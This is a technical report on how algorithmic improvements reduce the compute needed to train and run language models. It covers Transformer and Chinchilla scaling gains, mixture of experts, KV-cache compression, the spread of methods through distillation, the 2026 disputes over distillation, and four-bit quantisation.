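The gain may differ between small and large training runs. If f(C) is the gain at a compute budget of C, the new method needs C ÷ f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. The gain measured on a small model also applies to a large one if f is constant, but underestimates the large model's gain if f rises with C.

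### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from historical results. They collected the scores of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text and fitted a formula of this form:

**loss = A ÷ (N × g)^α + B ÷ (D × h)^β**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The factors g and h represent better methods and grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a later model behaves as if it had more weights and training text than it does.

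In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their ten best fits together give a halving time of 7.8 months, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They call this extrapolation naive. They saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that some methods may help only at large scale.

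### What small experiments recover

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain by retraining. (Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, the earlier study of benchmark costs.) Nearly all current language models are Transformers. The team trained a tiny one, with 3.6 million weights, and measured how much computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

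| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks the position of each token | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Lets a layer compute more than weighted sums | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05 |

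Each change alone saves less than half the computation, and together they save less than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the Transformer's predecessor, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete old and new models. This is probably because the parts of a modern model suit one another. An old part does more damage in a modern model than in the model it came from, so each ablation exaggerates the gain.

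Some improvements are hard to test on such small models. Gundlach and colleagues take the gains for these from other studies, using factors of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Two gains that grow with scale

Much of the missing factor may come from methods that save more in larger training runs. The most important is the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads one token at a time and stores everything it remembers in a fixed number of values. The Transformer's *attention* lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

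Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because some of the next token is unpredictable for any model, and fitted these curves:

- **Transformer:** loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- **LSTM:** loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as the compute budget C grows. At equal loss, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. The advantage is 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer with four post-2017 components reverted has nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so those components give a roughly constant gain across budgets.

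The other scale-dependent gain comes from dividing computation better between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a developer can use the same amount of computation to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

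For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, typical of notable models in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens of text. The formulas Gundlach and colleagues use for Chinchilla give 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, and reach the same loss with 3.7 times less computation. This compute-equivalent gain rises with scale, from 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 7 at 10²³. It doesn't include the savings from running the model, which is also much cheaper because the model is smaller.

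Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2023 budgets, replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule a 3.7-fold gain, and everything that doesn't depend on scale a 2.6-fold gain. Together, that is a gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, with 72% from the Transformer and 16% from Chinchilla.

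They put the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate at 6.5-fold, but this compares gains over different periods. Their 3,360-fold gain covers the eleven years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers nine. If the compute needed halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 90,000-fold, so the gap is closer to 28-fold.

### Testing the extrapolation

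The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, estimated by the rule of six operations per weight per token. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to a budget about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent can produce a large error in the extrapolated result.

They tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the curves must still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the other constants stay the same, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the curves no longer fit the experiments. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

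The LSTM curve is probably less reliable than the Transformer curve. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and shrink the gain. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which may understate the gain, because Transformers could benefit more from long texts.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a gain of only 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), even at budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP. But their formula uses the same exponents for old and new designs, so if the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, it would count much of that growth as general progress over time.

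The true total could therefore be up to about ten times higher or lower than estimated. It is more certain that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it, because this held in all these tests.

### Why small developers gain less

Methods that save the most compute at large scale help developers with small compute budgets less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms has made training at 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues' paper, compares two developers between 2017 and 2025. The one that always trains with 10¹⁸ FLOP gains a factor of 155, while the one whose compute budget grows with those of the leading laboratories gains a factor of 21,400.

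Small developers can still benefit if a larger one publishes its weights, since they then don't have to train the model themselves.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers, because that gain is assumed to stay at a factor of 2. A developer who already uses Transformers therefore can't infer much about next year's savings from a historical rate of threefold a year.

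### Better data

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers all used the same collection of text, so they can't measure improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

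Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, compared with 3.7-fold from better designs. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset draws on the whole web, and its makers used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

Together, the changes raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with about 3-fold a year in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, so here too the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains.

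The choice of test favours some data over others. One collection that added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the 2019 pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Their result is good evidence that data matters at small scale, but it doesn't establish how much of the progress in the largest models comes from data. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* also suggests that most measured software progress may come from data quality.

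### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts. A *router* scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the token uses only those experts' weights.

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models to compare this design with ordinary *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. With computation per token held constant, loss kept falling as they added experts and the active share shrank, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. The advantage over dense models also grew with the training budget.

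From these results they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. They tested this by training a mixture with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the computation, but it takes up nearly three times as much memory.

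Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for this design. Forethought argues that this is too low, citing Tian and colleagues' result and another study that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and make an even larger share of it depend on scale.

DeepSeek's models have become steadily sparser. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) described a 16-billion-weight model that used about 17% of its weights per token and matched a dense 7-billion-weight model with 40% of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its 671 billion weights, and V4-Pro uses 3% of its 1.6 trillion.

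*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives V3's training compute as 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for the dense Qwen-2.5 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B. This comparison is weaker evidence than a retraining experiment because different companies trained these models on different data.

The saving in memory reads shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. Suppose each token uses 4 of 64 experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 50 tokens will use about 96% of the experts, so the chip has to read almost all the weights. It still does far less arithmetic than it would for a dense model of the same total size.

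### Sharing and compressing the KV cache

Users can share one reading of the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache. Attention runs in several parallel *heads*, and in the original design each head stores its own keys and values for every token. The size of the cache is

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × stored heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

where the 2 stands for keys and values.

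Sharing keys and values between attention heads shrinks the cache. Qwen-2.5 72B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, but every group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, so each layer stores eight sets instead of 64. With 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number, the cache takes 328 kilobytes per token. Without sharing, it would take 2.6 megabytes.

**Compression** goes further. For each token, DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* stores one short list of numbers per layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all its heads. The model learns what to put in the list during training. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the list's length as 576 numbers in DeepSeek-V2. Lists of the same length in V3's 61 layers take up 70 kilobytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report.

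With a cache of 70 kilobytes per token, the B200 in the earlier 70-billion-weight example would have room for seven long sessions instead of one. A lone user would gain less. The maximum speed would rise from 46 to 54 tokens a second, because reading the weights would still take most of the time.

### Skipping most of the text

A model can also leave most of the cache unread. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small *indexer* that quickly scores every earlier token for relevance. The main attention step then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text. The whole cache must still stay in memory, because the selection may change with the next token.

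The V3.2 study comes close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek started from its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, changed only the attention mechanism and continued training. The new model scored about the same on standard tests and four points higher on an independent test of long documents. It also ran considerably faster on long texts. But it was trained on 944 billion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss of quality from the new attention mechanism.

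The 2026 models combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes some layers that merge the entries of neighbouring tokens and then select among the merged entries, and others that merge far more tokens and read every merged entry. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per new token and 10% of its cache, even though it has more active weights. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache.

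The newest version, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shares one cache between several layers and stores the main part of that cache in four bits per number. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model.

| Model | Main way of shrinking the cache | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | Heads share keys and values | 516 KB | 52 GB |
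| Qwen-2.5 72B | Heads share keys and values | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One compressed list per layer | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Merged tokens | about 3.6 KB | 0.36 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged tokens, layers share a cache | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

The first three figures assume two bytes per number, so some of the later reduction comes from storing numbers in fewer bits.

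V4.1-Flash also reduces the computation needed to read prompts. The upper half of its layers builds its long-range cache from the output of the lower half, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers. The model uses 8 billion weights per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Agents benefit most because they read far more than they write. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter.

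DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training data and number of weights, so comparing them can't show how the smaller cache affects quality.

Choosing which tokens to read now takes much of the processing time for long texts. The indexer still has to compare each new token with all the earlier entries, so the total work of choosing grows with the square of the text's length. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reports that V4-Flash spends 53% of its time on this selection when reading a million-token prompt. For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the share is 58%. *AttentionIndex* proposes first narrowing the search to a limited set of candidates, and V4.1-Flash does something similar in its upper layers.

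These designs help a home user less than a data centre, because the weights still have to fit in memory. At half a byte each, V4-Flash's 284 billion weights take 142 gigabytes. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its main network, or 276 gigabytes, plus 196 billion in lookup tables. A 24-gigabyte graphics card could easily hold V4.1-Flash's cache for a long conversation, but not its weights.

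## Comparisons of released models: how discoveries spread without being paid for again

DeepSeek published the designs of its compressed caches, so any developer can now build a model with them without repeating DeepSeek's experiments. Hardware savings don't spread this way, because every new B200 needs its own $2,900 of memory.

### Finding a method and using it again

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A design is *nonrival*, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others. Developing it is therefore a fixed cost that somebody has to pay only once.

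Much of that cost goes on experiments that lead nowhere or settle a single question. The Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide computation between model size and text, and their answer fits in one sentence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this kind of research:

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

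Doubling the compute for experiments without hiring anyone would raise the rate of progress by 37%. Some discoveries also need large experiments. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵, so a laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale might well drop it.

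Suppose developer A tries 40 ideas in small training runs at $250,000 each, then tests the best five in large runs at $6 million each. One idea works and halves the compute needed for training. The search costs $40 million in total. Ten smaller developers read about the method, and each spends $1 million to implement and check it.

| | Developer A | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $40 million | – |
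| Implementing and checking | included in search | $1 million |
| Training run with the old method | $100 million | $20 million |
| Training run with the new method | $50 million | $10 million |
| Net saving on the first run | $10 million | $9 million |

Together the eleven developers save $150 million on training from a search that cost $50 million. No follower would have paid for the search on its own, because the method saves only $10 million a run. But A now competes with firms that have no search costs to recover. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that competitive markets therefore spend too little on research. A can protect its investment, at least for a while, by keeping the method secret.

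### How methods get out

**Papers** spread discoveries most directly. Google's researchers described the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture very close to DeepSeek-V3's, including the compressed cache. Developers tend to disclose less in their papers about how they chose and cleaned their training data.

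**Open code and weights** give away more. The code that runs an open-weight model specifies its architecture exactly, and anyone can continue training from the finished weights instead of starting with random numbers. Reusing weights this way is very common. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models.

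Staff who change companies can take unwritten knowledge with them. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on OpenAI's 2020 study of how models improve with scale, and the following year they helped found Anthropic. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements barring employees from joining a competitor.

Finally, a developer may **rediscover** a method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, but it hid the raw reasoning and published few details of the training. Rivals still learned from o1 that reinforcement learning on long reasoning was worth paying for. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training. It is unclear how much of R1 was independent work, because OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's models.

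### Distillation

Using one model's outputs to train another is called distillation. The first model is the *teacher* and the second, usually smaller, is the *student*. A typical procedure for a reasoning model has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer checks the answers, for example by running the code, and discards the wrong ones.
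4. The student trains on the remaining text. At each position it predicts the teacher's next token, and the training program adjusts its weights to make that token more likely.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, the student can learn to reproduce both figures, instead of learning only that the next token was "Canberra". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised this version of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Outsiders who pay for access to a closed model usually get only the text.

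*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with direct training on two copies of the same base model, Qwen's 32-billion-weight one. DeepSeek trained one copy directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and distilled R1 into the other by training it on about 800,000 examples prepared with that much larger model.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
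| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test. DeepSeek also considered distillation cheaper, but added that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't include any of R1's own training in the cost of the distilled model.

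*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., Apple, 2025) found that distillation beats training the student model directly, up to a certain compute budget, if the teacher model already exists or will be used for many students. If a developer would have to train a teacher for only one student, training the student directly is better.

A developer can buy a teacher model's answers for very little. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 5,000 tokens per answer and a price of $10 per million tokens, 800,000 answers would cost $40,000.

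### Shared progress and private advantages

Experiments like DeepSeek's can't reveal how widely useful methods have spread, since for that one needs models from many developers. Mertens and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *The Price of Progress*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted this regression:

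**logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder**

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the logit, so an effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The period effect, which measures shared progress, is 0.69 higher for the last nine months than for the first year. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical result from late 2024.

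The middles of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold that Ho and colleagues found for earlier models. But this rate depends heavily on the sample. Applying the same conversion to the separate regressions for ten major developers gives 51-fold for their larger models and 1.7-fold for their smaller ones. The difference would fit the retraining experiments, in which the most important methods saved more at larger scale. But each of these regressions has only 61 models, and the figure for small models is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

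The differences between developers are larger than the shared progress. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as much. Models from the same firm also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of the less efficient models may be specialised for other work, and some may be experiments that went badly.

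Mertens and colleagues found the most dramatic fall in compute at a modest score of 15% after correction for guessing, which is equivalent to knowing the answer to about one question in seven. The smallest amount of compute used to reach that score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

Distillation explains much of the 50-fold fall in training compute from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 2.5 × 10²¹. Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a finished 15-billion-weight model and distilling the original into what was left. The original had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six operations per weight per token, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2. Minitron's 2.5 × 10²¹ covers only its own training. A small model takes very little compute to make once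 a suitable teacher exists, but Nvidia could not have made Minitron from scratch with a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute.

### Does this mean that methods spread slowly?

The developer effects persist, which leads Mertens and colleagues to conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. If every useful method reached all developers at once, their efficiency would rise together, and the gain would appear in the period effect, leaving little difference between firms. In the 50-fold fall, developer effects contributed about as much as shared progress, 0.8 against 0.7 on the logit scale.

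A persistent gap doesn't prove that a particular method stayed secret, because a leading firm might find new methods as fast as its rivals copy the old ones. At 3.5-fold improvement a year, a constant lead of eight months would produce a 2.3-fold advantage, the same as DeepSeek's. A 61-fold advantage would require a lead of more than three years, which is longer than the period the dataset covers, so something else must be contributing.

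Distillation is one possible explanation. Mertens and colleagues count access to teacher models as part of a developer's private advantage, and Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on text generated by larger OpenAI models. Training data that resemble exam questions are another possible explanation. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a test of competition mathematics, the spread within firms grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics. That kind of advantage may be much smaller on other tasks.

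The developer effects are therefore good evidence that firms differ, but weaker evidence about how long a discovery takes to spread. Measuring that would require tracing individual methods from the first firm that used them to the others, which is difficult when the first firm hasn't announced them.

### How fast training gets cheaper at a fixed ability

Another method is to track the smallest training run that reaches a given level of ability, regardless of who invented the techniques it uses. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

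A less formal calculation gives much higher rates. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several index scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

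| Estimate | What counts as the same ability | Compute divided each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss when predicting text | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Position on a scale built from many benchmarks | 6 |
| Index calculation, median | Intelligence Index score | 16 |
| Index calculation, weighted average | Intelligence Index score | 57 |

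The lines behind the last two rows range from about a twofold fall per year to a 30,000-fold fall, and the steepest is based on less than seven months of data. Leaving out two models with very large training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowers the average from 57 to 44 but doesn't change the median, so the median is the safer figure. The analyst who made the calculation expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

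The index calculation probably gives higher rates than Ho and colleagues' 2024 study partly because it counts more kinds of improvement. The study measured loss on ordinary text, which misses most of what a model learns after its initial training. The index uses benchmark scores, which include that later learning. They also include the benefits of distillation, although the student's compute total leaves out the compute used for its teacher. Some gains in benchmark scores aren't compute savings, because test questions can leak into training data and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference.

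A cut in training compute lowers the price of an answer by a smaller factor. If a developer shrinks the model and its training text in the same proportion, a 16-fold cut in training compute leaves a quarter of the weights, so each token needs about a quarter of the arithmetic and memory reads. By the same reasoning, the sixfold annual rate would make tokens about 2.4 times cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms contribute about a threefold fall in prices each year, which lies between these fourfold and 2.4-fold reductions.

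### Compute or algorithms at the frontier

Old abilities can be reproduced cheaply, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which explains only 32% of the differences among all 809 models. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, and they estimate from their regression that this growth alone would have produced more than the whole improvement in performance.

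Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, takes nearly the opposite view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may still have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models.

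The two statements cover different periods and different kinds of model. The MIT data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute those models used while reasoning. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

GPT-4.5 shows how much that exclusion can matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's article, gives several models' loss after their initial training on text and their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning evidently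 added ability that the initial training didn't. But it uses compute too, and these figures don't separate better methods from longer training. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the companies' models ran with different settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out.

Uncertain compute figures add to the disagreement. The regression uses an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Other outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁶, which would make the growth in compute since Llama 2 about 250-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the same coefficient of 0.79, compute would account for about three quarters of the improvement. However, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures came from the source of the higher estimate, and scale still dominated.

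Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute as well. Overestimates make scale look more important than it was, because a model that did well through good methods appears to have needed a huge training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he can't see their figures. In the regression, Anthropic's advantage over small developers is nearly ninefold, but the true advantage could be zero or many times larger.

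The balance may also have changed since the end of the MIT data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss on its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute would lower the loss too, so this alone doesn't identify the cause. One guess, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress.

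Compute probably drove most of the frontier's progress up to early 2025, and algorithms have probably mattered more since, at least at Anthropic. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A training run below 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore depend on much more research compute. In the example of developer A, this research is the $40 million search, which a follower doesn't have to repeat.

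### Secrecy and the measures of 2026

Developers can slow this kind of copying by publishing less. IT之家 reports that the leading laboratories usually keep even the amount of training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's has a competitive downside. Secrecy works best for data preparation and training methods, which users of a finished model can't inspect. It is less effective against distillation because customers can see the model's answers.

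In September 2026 several US agencies jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but the dispute is about using it on a closed model without the owner's permission, sometimes through false accounts.

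In October, Anthropic reported large volumes of requests intended to extract Claude's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company then restricted users' ability to edit the earlier part of a conversation, which had made the reasoning easier to extract, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls for such listings and for Congress to pass the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

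Some evidence suggests that the barriers work. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source expected new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to delay the release further. The two kinds of restriction reinforce each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken chip controls, since a developer that learns from a rival's model needs less compute.

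These measures cannot withdraw what is already public. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them to train other models. The restrictions should therefore slow the spread of abilities from the newest closed models much more than from older ones. Developers can also look for savings in model design. In the month when GLM-5.5 was expected but not released, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

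## Accuracy tests: storing models in fewer bits

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make it cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. But the numbers become less precise, which can make the model's answers worse. Researchers measure the loss in accuracy by giving the model the same tests before and after quantisation.

### Rounding eight weights to four bits

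Many developers train their models in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible combinations, while four have only 16. In FP4, the 4-bit floating-point format that recent chips support, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

Most weights are far smaller than 6, so a block of neighbouring weights shares a *scale*. Software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value and stores that. To recover the weight, the chip multiplies the stored value by the scale. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) gives a common rule for choosing the scale, which is to divide the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the largest weight by four. In the block below, the largest weight is 0.60, so the scale is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 0.125.

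| Weight | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | Recovered weight | Recovered if the last weight is 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −2.56 | −3 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 2.96 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| −0.20 | −1.60 | −1.5 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 2.16 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.5 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4.80 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

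The average error is 0.03, or 12% of the weights' average size. The last column shows the same block with 4.8 in place of 0.60. The scale rises to 1, and four of the other seven weights become zero. The error in those seven rises from 10% of their average size to 70%.

Engineers call a value like 4.8 an *outlier*. It increases the error so much because the largest value sets the scale for the whole block. Smaller blocks limit this effect. If every four weights had their own scale, the outlier wouldn't affect the first four, and their error would be 10% instead of 55%.

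But every scale takes up space. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 values one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, which take 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. It also has one scale for each whole matrix, which adds almost nothing. NVFP4's block scales don't have to be powers of two, so the scale for the original block could be about 0.1, which would put the largest weight almost exactly at 6.

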